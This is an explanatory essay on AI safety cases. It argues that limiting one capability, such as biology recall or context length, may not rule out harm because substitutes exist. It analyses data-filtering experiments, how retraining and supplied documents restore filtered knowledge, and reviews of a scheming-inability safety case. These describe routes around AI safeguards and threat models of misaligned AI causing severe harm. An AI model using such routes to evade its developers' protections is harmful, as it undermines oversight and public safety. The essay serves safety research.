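# Substitute routes: why limiting one AI capability may not rule out a dangerous outcome

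## When limiting one ability fails to rule out an outcome

Many arguments that an AI system is safe rest on something the system cannot do. Suppose a developer removes virology texts from a language model's training data. The model then gives vague or wrong answers about how to grow a dangerous virus, and the developer concludes that it cannot help anyone make a biological weapon. This conclusion rests on the unstated assumption that the facts must come from the model's memory. If a user can paste in a textbook chapter, or the model can search the web, the gap in its memory may matter much less.

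Recall here is a *component*, meaning an ability or resource that a system may have or lack. Planning and computing power are also components. The developer's conclusion is a *single-component bound*, a claim that some outcome is impossible or unlikely because one component is missing or limited. Whether such a bound holds depends mostly on whether anything else can do that component's job.

### Inability arguments

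Single-component bounds usually appear as part of an *inability argument*, the argument that an AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if anyone could download it and remove its restrictions. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard form. Inability arguments are used within safety cases, which are structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is unlikely to do serious harm in a given setting. The nuclear, aviation and rail industries also use safety cases. A safety case can instead argue that monitoring would stop the system, or that the system would behave well although it could do harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an early safety case based on inability, in which the developer breaks "too weak to cause serious harm" down into a list of red lines and shows that the system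 crosses none of them.

The argument starts with a red team, a group that plays the attacker and lists strategies that users, or the system itself, might use to cause the harm. Since nobody wants to test whether a model can build a weapon, the red team designs *proxy tasks*, safe substitutes chosen so that a system that fails them could not carry out the strategy either. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who asks a chatbot for weapon instructions. Their proxy task is a set of questions on bioweapon development, with 50% accuracy as the threshold. Developers then train the system further on demonstrations of the task (*fine-tuning*) and check that it still fails. Even if it does, the argument rests on premises that no single test establishes. Fine-tuning must bring out what the system can do, the system must not gain the ability after release, and the red team must be about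 as good as real attackers at thinking up strategies.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) fills in this outline for cyberattacks. The template, from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the British government's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), starts from risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method and a target. In one, a technical non-expert uses the AI system to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. If the AI system cannot raise the non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" on those exercises, the developer may rule out that risk model.

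In their template, Goemans and colleagues propose testing at least the "easiest" risk models, reasoning that a system that cannot manage the least sophisticated attacks is unlikely to manage harder ones. This works if attacks have the same order of difficulty for people and AI systems, but they may not. A system might fail at an attack that people find easy and still succeed at one that they find difficult because it is tedious and takes great patience.

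In *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a plain summary of the work, the AI Security Institute describes the reasoning in the formal template as the implicit argument behind every use of capability tests to show that a system is safe.

### Why a failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one

A system that solves a task has the ability, at least for that task, but a failure can mean either that the system lacks the ability or that the testers did not find a way to bring it out. Bringing out an ability is called *elicitation*. Methods include writing better prompts, training the model further and building a better *scaffold*, the software that gives a model tools and memory and calls it repeatedly.

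Passing a test can be stronger evidence that a system has an ability than failing is that it lacks one. Suppose that an incapable system always fails a certain test, and that a capable one fails it a quarter of the time because the elicitation is clumsy. A tester who starts at even odds should be certain of the ability after a pass, but after a failure, the tester's confidence that the ability is absent should rise only from 50% to 80%. Even this calculation assumes that the tester knows how often capable systems fail, which nobody has a good way of measuring.

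Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that passing a test sets a lower bound on what a system can do, but failing one sets no upper bound. Their best illustration is from 2024. GPT-4 Turbo, now long out of date, exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common type of software flaw, on a benchmark named CyberSecEval 2. A project named Naptime then gave the model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. The model itself had not changed, so the 5% reflected how it was tested rather than the limit of what it could do.

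According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, a capability claim that doesn't describe how testers elicited the capability is only a claim about a testing configuration. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance further, and treats how much effort testers should put into elicitation as an open question.

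Clymer and colleagues are less pessimistic about inability arguments than Barnett and Thiergart. They regard a failure after fine-tuning on good demonstrations as strong evidence that the system cannot do the task, at least by the strategies in the demonstrations. They also want developers to show a *margin of safety* by testing easier versions of the dangerous task and finding that the system fails those too. GPT-2, for example, could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and a better prompt would not have made it capable of causing a catastrophe. Barnett and Thiergart accept a similar argument for misuse by people, where evaluators need to match only what attackers could elicit, not the system's full potential, but they doubt that current evaluators do so.

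The two positions are fairly compatible, because inability arguments depend mostly on the margin between a system's test scores and the danger threshold, and that margin shrinks as systems improve. Clymer and colleagues rate these tests "strong" on the confidence they can give and "weak" on how far they extend to more powerful systems, and the AI Security Institute likewise says confidence should fall as scores approach a danger threshold. For the most advanced systems, much of the margin has gone. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which draws on a conference of more than 100 participants from 13 countries, several developers report that their evaluations no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse, and some report the same for cyberattacks. It adds that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Even so,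 the AI Security Institute points out that a developer who relies on safeguards against misuse still has to argue that the system is not capable enough to cause harm on purpose.

### Routes, substitutes and blocking sets

Even if testers correctly conclude that a system lacks an ability, a dangerous outcome may still be reachable without it. Better elicitation would settle only whether the system has the ability.

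The same logic appears in J. L. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965), which asks what investigators mean when they say that a short-circuit caused a house fire. Mackie answers that the short-circuit belonged to a set of conditions that together were enough to start the fire, but would not have been enough without it. Other sets of conditions could also have started a fire. The short-circuit would not have set the house on fire if there had been no flammable material nearby, or if there had been a sprinkler in the right spot, and an overturned oil stove could have started a fire without a short-circuit. Mackie called a condition like the short-circuit an *inus condition*, from the initials of "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient".

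Let A be the short-circuit, B the inflammable material and C the absence of a sprinkler. Then ABC is a *minimal sufficient condition* because it is enough for the fire and contains nothing superfluous. If DEF, GHI and so on are all the other minimal sufficient conditions, the fire breaks out exactly when "ABC or DEF or GHI or …" is true. Two of Mackie's side remarks apply directly to AI. A factor that appears in every such set is necessary for the result. A factor may also be *replaceable*, meaning that a different factor could take its place in a set and the set would still be sufficient.

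A *route* is a set of components that together suffice for an outcome, but would not suffice if any one of them were removed. A *substitute* is anything that does the job of a missing or weak component, so that the outcome remains possible. A *blocking set* is a set of components whose removal closes every route, so it must include at least one component from each.

Epidemiologists call the same structure "causal pies", and *Assessing causality in epidemiology* traces the idea back to Mackie. The tuberculosis bacterium is part of every sufficient set for tuberculosis, so removing it would end the disease. Overcrowding is part of only some, so better housing would prevent some cases but not others. The causes of heart attacks overlap less from case to case. A younger woman's sufficient set may include smoking and oral contraceptives, as in the example in *Educational note*, while an older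 man's may include neither. According to *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, modern epidemiology starts from the premise that most diseases can arise from many different sufficient sets. This isn't evidence about AI, but it suggests that a claim that an outcome has only one route needs to be shown rather than assumed.

Engineers' terms for routes and blocking sets can be confusing. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) describes fault trees, diagrams in which analysts work backwards from an unwanted "top event" to its causes. *Finding minimal cut sets in combined event- and fault tree systems* (Vatn, 2011) defines a *cut set* as a set of basic events that together guarantee the top event. If the harm is the top event, a minimal cut set is a route, and a blocking set is what Vatn calls a *path set*. If an engineer instead draws the harmful outcome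 as a system that "works", the names swap, and the blocking set is called a cut set.

### A worked example

Take an outcome that has three requirements. Someone or something has to make a plan (P). The necessary facts have to come from somewhere, either from the model's recall (K, for knowledge) or from search (S). And the work has to come out right, either because the system is reliable (R) or because it can make many attempts (M) with a *checker*, anything that tells a right result from a wrong one, such as a test that runs the code. In logical form the outcome needs

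P and (K or S) and (R or M).

That gives four routes: P-K-R, P-K-M, P-S-R and P-S-M. Three minimal sets of removals block them all: P alone, K and S together, or R and M together.

Suppose an analyst estimates that the probability of each component being present is 0.5 for P, 0.1 for K, 0.9 for S, 0.2 for R and 0.8 for M, and assumes that the five are independent. If the analyst considers only the route through recall and reliability, the estimate for the outcome is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01. But S can substitute for K, and M for R. The probability that at least one of K and S is present is 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.91, and the probability that at least one of R and M is present is 1 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.84. The outcome's probability is therefore 0.5 × 0.91 × 0.84, or about 0.382. The first estimate is too low by a factor of nearly 40 because it leaves out three routes, even though the component probabilities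 are correct.

Removing components one at a time shows which limits matter:

| What a developer removes | Chance of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.382 |
| Recall (K) | 0.378 |
| Reliability (R) | 0.364 |
| Many checked attempts (M) | 0.091 |
| Search (S) | 0.042 |
| Planning (P) | 0 |
| Recall and search (K, S) | 0 |
| Reliability and attempts (R, M) | 0 |

Erasing recall entirely, which might take a lot of work, lowers the risk by less than half a percentage point, because search would probably be available anyway. Removing search lowers it by a factor of nine, because the substitute for search is poor. How much a limit on one component helps therefore depends on how good the substitute is, and the limit can be well worth having even when it doesn't rule out the outcome.

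Limiting one component rules out the outcome only if a stricter condition holds: every route must use that component. Here, only planning meets that condition. Routes that share a component also add less risk than you would expect from their number. The four separate route probabilities sum to 0.5, but the probability of the outcome is lower because the routes overlap.

The assumption of independence is doubtful because the same training makes a model better at many things at once. If the abilities can depend on each other in any way, the probability of the outcome can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5. The probability of the route P-K-R is at most 0.1, the chance that recall is present, so the single-route estimate is always too low.

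Dependence between abilities can also support an inability argument, because a model that is weak in one ability tends to be weak in others. If testers find poor recall in a small, badly trained model, they have reason to expect poor search and planning too, and should lower the estimate of 0.382 considerably. They have no such reason if a developer deliberately removed recall and left everything else alone. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) accepts gaps in a set of tests, provided that failure on the existing tests strongly predicts failure on the missing ones.

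They are stricter about the map of abilities behind the tests, which must contain every capability that could lead to the harm, and they know of no agreed procedure for ensuring this. The worked example has the same weakness, because planning is a blocking set only if the list of routes is complete. If a human accomplice can supply the plan, there are four new routes, none of which requires the system to plan.

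In its safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned AI, one with aims its developers did not intend, can cause severe harm only if it has both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness. Situational awareness is roughly a grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in. If the argument is right, each ability is a blocking set by itself, and showing that the model lacks either one is enough. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, looked for routes that need neither. To show that severe harm does not require exceptional stealth, they pointed to two accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012 an erroneous software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out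 more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million.

Knight Capital is the weaker example because its losses fell below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. The CrowdStrike case exceeded that threshold, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. Both were human accidents, and an AI system would still need access to a similarly privileged channel. Even so, one exception is enough to disprove a claim about every route, and the reviewers found little in DeepMind's paper to support the premise that ordinary oversight prevents such harm. They also considered the model's failures on the stealth and awareness tests only weak evidence that it would lack those abilities in deployment.

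### Full replacement and partial compensation

Real substitutes come in degrees, unlike the letters in the worked example, which are either present or absent. Sometimes a substitute replaces a component fully. If a model can look up every fact it needs and use it correctly, its own recall no longer matters. More often a substitute compensates only in part, and the question is then how much of it is needed to make up for a given weakness. This amount is the *exchange rate*.

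Repeated attempts, for example, can make up for a low success rate. Suppose that a system gets a task right 20% of the time, that its attempts are independent, and that a checker recognises every success without error. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which passes 90% at 11 attempts. If the success rate falls to 2%, passing 90% takes 114 attempts. More attempts don't help if the success rate is zero, and without a checker nobody can tell which of the 114 attempts to keep.

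Whether 114 attempts amount to a barrier depends on the task. A program can fail a hundred times in an afternoon with almost no loss to the attacker, whereas each physical experiment might use up scarce material or attract attention. The 0.8 for many checked attempts in the worked example therefore depends on how many attempts the attacker can make. If an attacker could make only 11, the chance of success would drop from about 91% to about 20% when the success rate per attempt fell from 20% to 2%. Lower reliability would then help somewhat, even though repeated attempts can substitute for reliability, because the attacker could not make enough of them.

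## A model trained without dangerous knowledge, then given documents

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a real experiment similar to the example of the developer who removes virology texts from a model's training data. The researchers, from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained language models from scratch on data without certain biology texts. They then tested what the models could recall and what they could answer when given the relevant passage. A revised version appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

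Limiting the model's knowledge is supposed to limit the danger, because a model that never read the dangerous texts cannot help anyone with their contents. In *Deep Ignorance*, a plain account of the paper of the same title, EleutherAI argues that even if a user has broken down a model's refusals, the model is "unlikely to be helpful if it is entirely ignorant of dangerous knowledge". Stephen Casper, one of the paper's two lead authors, made a stronger claim on the University of Oxford's website, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

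Such a bound would matter most for *open-weight* models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. Their developers can't monitor how people use them or recall the copies. Developers add most safeguards after the main training, for example by teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, and attackers can usually undo these safeguards with at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Adding knowledge that a model never had looked harder.

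### How the filter worked

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages. The last 50 billion were half web pages and half more selective material, mostly scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions. They trained one model on all of this text and the others on what the filter left, repeating enough of it to bring the total back to 550 billion tokens so that less training could not explain a lower score.

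The filter starts with a list of 6,178 keywords. Another language model picked them out of 15,231 papers on the unwanted subjects, choosing scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. Any document with two or more of these terms is suspect. A small classifier, trained on about 200,000 labelled documents, can then identify which suspect documents to remove. The keyword list might flag a notice telling people to cover their coughs, but the classifier should let it through.

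For the 500 billion tokens of web text, the researchers used only the list and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of the total, or roughly 35 million documents. They accepted many false alarms. On a mixed test set, the list caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. For the last 50 billion tokens, they tried two filters. The "strong filter" again used the list alone and removed 9.36% of documents, while the "weak filter" kept flagged documents that the classifier judged harmless and removed 4.96%. Even running both stages on all the data would have added less than 1% to the computation required for training.

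### What the filtered models could recall

To measure recall, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option questions that experts wrote about fairly harmless biology related to what a weapon-maker would need to know. Inability arguments rely on proxy tasks like this one, which is easy to game. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. For 405 of the 1,273 questions, three other language models all picked the right answer when shown only the options.

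O'Brien and colleagues therefore reported scores without those 405. They also made a fill-in version in which the model sees only the question, so it cannot eliminate implausible options. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to the four answers.

| Training data | Multiple choice, guessable questions dropped | Fill-in | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
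| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |

The bound held on the fill-in questions. The strong filter lowered the score to the level of guessing and barely changed general ability. When the researchers gave a filtered and an unfiltered model extra training on nearly 100,000 exam-style documents, both gained about two points and the gap between them remained, so unfamiliarity with exam questions doesn't explain the filtered models' lower scores.

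The multiple-choice scores are less impressive, since the weak filter removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. The remaining lead may come from test-taking tricks that still worked after the clean-up, or from ordinary biology that the filter left in.

The unfiltered model had also learned little of the material that the filter was meant to remove. It beat guessing by only 11 points on the fill-in questions, because the researchers stopped training once it passed 50% on the full benchmark and used the rest of their computing budget for filtering experiments. A much larger model would learn more of the unwanted material, and it might also be better at inferring what the filter had removed.

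Still, a developer could build an inability argument on these numbers. On the full WMDP-Bio benchmark, the unfiltered model scored 52.8% and the filtered models scored about 40%. Under the 50% threshold in Clymer and colleagues' chatbot example, the unfiltered model would count as dangerous and the filtered ones as safe.

### Training the knowledge back in

An attacker who downloads a filtered model can try to teach it what was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training their models on the papers that the benchmark's questions were drawn from, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. EleutherAI reports that all the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably lower than the unfiltered one.

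*Circuit breaking*, a safeguard that developers add after the main training, did much worse. It scrambles a model's internal activity whenever that activity resembles the patterns the unwanted subject produces. A little retraining on the papers undid it, and so did retraining on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. Retraining on the Wikipedia articles did not raise the filtered models' scores.

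Retraining can therefore substitute for the missing knowledge, but at this scale it replaced only part of it. How much protection that gives depends on what limits the attacker. Each of these attacks needed little computation, about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could easily run thousands more. They expect good training text to be scarcer. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to build, and text on truly dangerous subjects would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody knows how the effort of assembling such text relates to the damage it could do.

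For this reason, EleutherAI describes the models as tamper-resistant rather than tamper-robust, and hopes that resistance is enough against attackers who have little data. Casper's phrase "no basis" is too strong, because these models' scores rose when they were retrained.

Developers can make this substitute harder to use. *Deep Ignorance* tested mixing false biology documents into the training data but found no convincing benefit, and in some cases the false documents raised the filtered models' scores. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) had more success by filtering the training data and also interrupting the main training with steps that deliberately made the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, which in this case was medical. To bring a one-billion-parameter model trained this way up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical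 papers as with filtering alone. But this result applies to retraining the model, which a user who pastes a document into the prompt doesn't need to do.

### Supplying the passage

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, had predicted this problem a year before *Deep Ignorance*. They were writing about *unlearning*, the attempt to delete knowledge from a model after training. A language model can pick up a fact or a task from the text in its prompt, an ability known as *in-context learning*, so a user can put into the prompt what the developer took out of the model. Let M be the original model, X the unwanted material and M′ the model after unlearning it. Their claim is that an attacker can find a prompt for which

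M′(prompt + X) ≈ M(X).

Given the right text in its prompt, the altered model gives about the same answers on the subject as the original did. Even perfect unlearning wouldn't prevent this. It would produce a model equivalent to one that never saw the material, and they argue that such a model could still learn it from a prompt. The same applies to a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

In their example, a cat is anything with ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big, striped cat, and a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Suppose a developer perfectly deletes the concept of a tiger so that a model can never reason about tigers. If a user then tells the model that a tiger is a big, striped cat, it can reason about tigers again. The developer could also delete the concept of stripes, but then the model would lose zebras. Forbidden knowledge is often built from permitted knowledge in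 this way, so it is hard to remove everything someone could use to rebuild it.

*UnUnlearning* presents an argument but no experiment. O'Brien and colleagues supplied an experiment by writing a second test that they could give with or without the source text. They had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, turn 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers into 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had to have a single right answer that an expert would know without the abstract, and had to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The model being tested saw only the question in the *closed-book* version, and saw the abstract as well in the *open-book* version.

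The filtered models scored close to chance when they answered from memory, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they were given a passage to consult. EleutherAI reports that a small gap remained and suggests that the best answers may draw on both memory and the passage.

After retraining on about 300 million tokens, the filtered models still performed worse than the unfiltered one, but when given a single abstract of a few hundred tokens, they performed almost as well. The comparison is a little unfair, since the two results come from different question sets and somebody had already chosen the right abstract for each question. Retraining has to store facts for whatever question may come up later, but an attacker with a particular question in mind doesn't need the model to store anything.

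Another reason for the open-book result is that the filter removed facts about one subject but left general ability, including reading, intact. That selectivity made filtering attractive. A filter that also prevented the model from using a biology abstract would probably have damaged its reading of other scientific text.

A safety case should include results from running the proxy task with documents available. If the researchers had tested the model only without documents, they would have correctly found that it lacked the knowledge, but they could have wrongly inferred that it would be unable to answer the questions in use.

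### From one abstract to real research

Open-book success on these questions shows that the filtered models could look up an answer, but not that they could do an expert's work. Claude was told to write questions that were trivial to answer with the abstract, so a model that passes may still be unable to plan an experiment or notice that a paper is wrong. Neither version tested practical laboratory skill.

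The test also didn't require the model to search for the documents. EleutherAI compares it to retrieval that always works, with nothing noisy, misleading or contradictory in the results. A real user, or a model with a search tool, has to know what to look for and find it among worse sources, often several times. Suppose a task needs ten facts, and for each one a model finds the right source 80% of the time and reads it correctly 90% of the time. If these chances are independent, the model gets any single fact 72% of the time but all ten only about 4% of the time. Searching again would help if there were a way to tell which facts were wrong.

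O'Brien and colleagues did not give their models a search engine. The models had no training as chatbots or agents, so they would probably have used one badly. Newer systems are much better prepared. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents retrieval as a fundamental capability for systems that need knowledge beyond their training data. It divides retrieval into stages, including indexing the documents, writing the query and composing the answer, each of which can fail separately.

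Developers now train models to find answers they cannot recall. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes questions that a program built from chains of web pages so that a model could not answer them from memory. The developers discarded any question that the model could answer without tools, then trained it on searches that had ended in the right answer. They made more than 100,000 training examples. A model trained this way is better at working without recall, whatever the reason for the gap in its memory. This work does not measure how a filtered model would do on a hazardous task with live search, but it suggests that developers are working to raise figures like the 72% in the example.

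One objection to worrying about search is that an attacker could find the same information without a language model, so the model adds little. O'Brien and colleagues made this point in a 2025 footnote, and it seems right for a single fact. It is weaker when the attacker has to find and combine hundreds of facts, because the model then contributes labour as well as information.

Kyle O'Brien, the other lead author, has since changed his mind. He wrote on the forum LessWrong in autumn 2026 that the footnote relied too heavily on the chatbots of summer 2025 (O'Brien, 2026). He knows how to program and could look up whatever he forgets, yet he gets "tremendous uplift" from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. This is one person's experience with code, and biology may differ. But it is a good counterexample to the general claim that a tool adds little for someone who could have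 found the information anyway.

O'Brien also worries that the paper painted "a too rosy picture" of filtering. He now thinks filtering alone isn't enough for open-weight models, and that developers need ways to stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material in its prompt as well as from learning it. He believes nobody yet knows how to do this robustly.

### Filtering as one layer

O'Brien and colleagues recommended combining filtering with other defences. Circuit breaking, though fragile under retraining, helped in the open-book test, where filtered models with circuit breakers often failed to answer even when the abstract was in the prompt. Filtering limits what the model can recall and circuit breaking limits what it can do with a document, so together they come closer to a blocking set than either does alone. They still fell short of one, because every combination tested failed against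 an attacker who also combined methods.

The prospects are better for a model that stays on its developer's servers, because the developer can screen what goes into the prompt and decide which databases the model may consult. The longer version of the paper describes the open-book result as an advantage in this setting. A company could train one model without the hazardous knowledge and connect it to a specialist library only for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers.

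Shumailov and colleagues likewise conclude that developers must filter what users type and what models answer. They expect such filters to be imperfect because the same request can be harmless in one context and harmful in another. Someone running a downloaded copy of a model can also leave the filters out.

A developer of open-weight models has no comparable control over the documents. The pages that O'Brien and colleagues removed from training came from the public web and published papers, so most of them presumably remained available to anyone who could find them. Filtering should help more when the material is obscure or scattered, because users will have more trouble finding documents to give the model.

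### Larger models in 2026

A model with 6.9 billion parameters is small, and the *Deep Ignorance* team asked for tests at other sizes. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities. They filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents because they had found that models can learn a good deal from short passages in otherwise harmless text. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in their larger models, which had up to 1.8 billion parameters. This is encouraging for the bound on recall, but larger models also tend to make better use of what is in their prompts, and it isn't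 clear which trend matters more.

The biggest public test so far concerns hacking. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). The model is more than 400 times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models. Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the training text and from the environments in which the model practised tasks, while trying to preserve its general programming skill. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the filtered model scored 81%, against 90.5% for a version without these measures (InternetUA, *Щоб не озброїти хакерів*, 2026, a Ukrainian report).

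The drop is small, possibly for the same reason as in the tiger example. Finding a flaw in a program depends heavily on understanding programs, an ability Moonshot wanted to keep. O'Brien and colleagues had guessed that filtering works best on precise facts that appear in only a small share of documents, and much of hacking doesn't fit that description. Even after filtering, Kimi K3.1 Pro outscored its predecessor on the same kind of task, so the filter removed less hacking ability than the new model had gained.

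## A model with limited memory, given an external store

The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* supplied the missing facts in an abstract of a few hundred tokens. Many tasks need far more text, but a language model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once. This limit, called the *context window*, covers instructions, documents, earlier conversation and the model's own reasoning. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, takes inputs of up to 272,000 tokens, or roughly 200,000 words. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026, takes a million tokens. The records of a year-long project can easily exceed both limits.

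A model with limited memory could store information outside itself, such as in a file. A bound based on the context window alone leaves out this substitute. Under that bound, a model cannot do work that requires more information than its window can hold. An analyst might use it to argue that a model couldn't run a fraud or plan an attack over many months, since it would lose track of what it had already done.

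### Why models lose track

Models often use a long text badly even when it fits in the context window, a problem called *context rot*. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) gave GPT-5 three kinds of task with inputs from about 8,000 to about a million tokens. GPT-5 remained good at finding one phrase hidden in unrelated text. Its scores fell at much shorter lengths when the answer depended on almost every line, and at even shorter lengths when it depended on almost every pair of lines.

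Dilution is probably part of the explanation. To process each token, a model takes weighted averages of information from earlier tokens, and the weights in each average sum to one. If one relevant token has 3,000 times the weight of each irrelevant one, it gets 75% of the total weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens but only 3% among 100,000. Real models compute many such averages and can learn to focus more sharply, which may be why they still find the single phrase.

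The number of pairs to compare also grows much faster than the list. A list of 100 entries contains 4,950 pairs, and a list of 1,000 contains 499,500. A model that reads the list once and then answers has little chance of comparing every pair, however well it remembers each entry.

A model forgets between sessions because developers normally fix its weights (its trained parameters) before release. Whatever it picks up during a session exists only in the context, which the software discards when the session ends. The next session starts from the same weights. Developers could keep training the model on each day's work, but that is very little data, and new training tends to damage abilities the model already had, a problem researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*.

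### How a recursive language model works

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, at MIT, get round the window by keeping the text out of it. Their *recursive language model* is an ordinary model inside a scaffold that works as follows:

1. The scaffold stores the user's whole input as a variable in a Python programming session.
2. The model sees only a short description of the input, including its length and its first few lines.
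3. The model writes code to inspect or split the text. The scaffold runs the code and shows the model only the beginning of any long output, so the window doesn't fill up.
4. The code can also call a language model on any piece of the text, as many times as necessary, and save the answers in new variables.
5. When the model puts its answer in a variable named "Final", the scaffold returns the contents to the user.

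Suppose a user supplies ten million tokens of company email and asks which customers complained twice about the same fault. The model could write a program that splits the text into messages and has a fresh copy of the model read each one and report who is complaining and about what. The program would collect the replies in a table and count the repeats. No copy would need to read more than one message, and the final list could be longer than any one copy could write.

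The usual alternative is *compaction*, in which the model summarises its context whenever the window is nearly full and continues from the summary. This works if some of the early detail no longer matters. In the email example it might fail, because the model would have to predict in January which complaints would recur in June.

### What the store adds, and what recursion adds

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 150 research questions, each with 1,000 documents totaling 6 to 11 million tokens. GPT-5 alone scored 0 because the documents did not fit in its context window. The recursive version, which used GPT-5 to write the main program and the cheaper GPT-5-mini to read the pieces, scored 91.3% at an average cost of 99 cents a question. Zhang and colleagues estimate that giving GPT-5-mini all the text would have cost $1.50 to $2.75 a question, if it had fit.

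On the pairs task, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 and the recursive version scored 58.0, even though the inputs were only 32,000 tokens long, well within GPT-5's window. A summarising agent also scored 0.1, presumably because it never had to summarise so short a text and so had no advantage over GPT-5 alone.

| Method, using GPT-5 | Research questions (6–11 million tokens) | Labelling and counting (131,000 tokens) | Comparing pairs (32,000 tokens) |
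|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarising agent | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent, text in a file | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive scaffold, no calls to models | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive scaffold, one level of calls | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Recursive scaffold, three levels of calls | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Storage was enough for the research questions, since each answer depended on a few documents that a search could find. An ordinary coding agent with the text in a file did slightly better than the recursive model. The input was at least 20 times as large as the context window, but this hardly affected the results, so the bound fails on these questions.

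The same coding agent scored only 4.8 on the pairs task. This task was difficult because it required so much reading and comparing, and keeping the entries in a file doesn't reduce that work. Programs that compare entries in a loop helped a lot, and programs that could also call models to interpret the entries helped more. The test had only 20 questions, so the exact scores are uncertain, but that uncertainty is too small to explain the gap between 0.1 and 58.0.

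### The substitute needs skill

A recursive model has to write working code, divide a problem sensibly and combine the results. Weaker models gained much less from the scaffold. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model with 480 billion parameters, rose from 0.1 to 23.1 on the pairs task, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B rose only from 0.1 to 4.3. Extra levels of calls raised GPT-5's score from 58.0 to 76.0 but slightly lowered Qwen3-Coder's. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to Qwen3-Coder's frequent syntax errors, which spread when each call could write its own faulty program.

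Strong models can also divide a problem badly. On a set of long reasoning problems, the scaffold raised the overall score of GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, from 38.7% to 50.6%, but its score on the mathematics problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. Adding hints about how to break the problems down raised the mathematics score to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%.

With an external store, the model therefore needs programming and planning skills instead of more memory. An inability argument could still work for a small model, which may lack both those skills and a large context window. It would be risky to apply the argument to a larger model just because its window is the same size.

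Models may also need little training to learn the skill. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,000 recordings of the larger Qwen model using the scaffold on unrelated tasks. The smaller model's scores rose by a median of 28%, and on three of the long-text tasks it came close to GPT-5 running without a scaffold.

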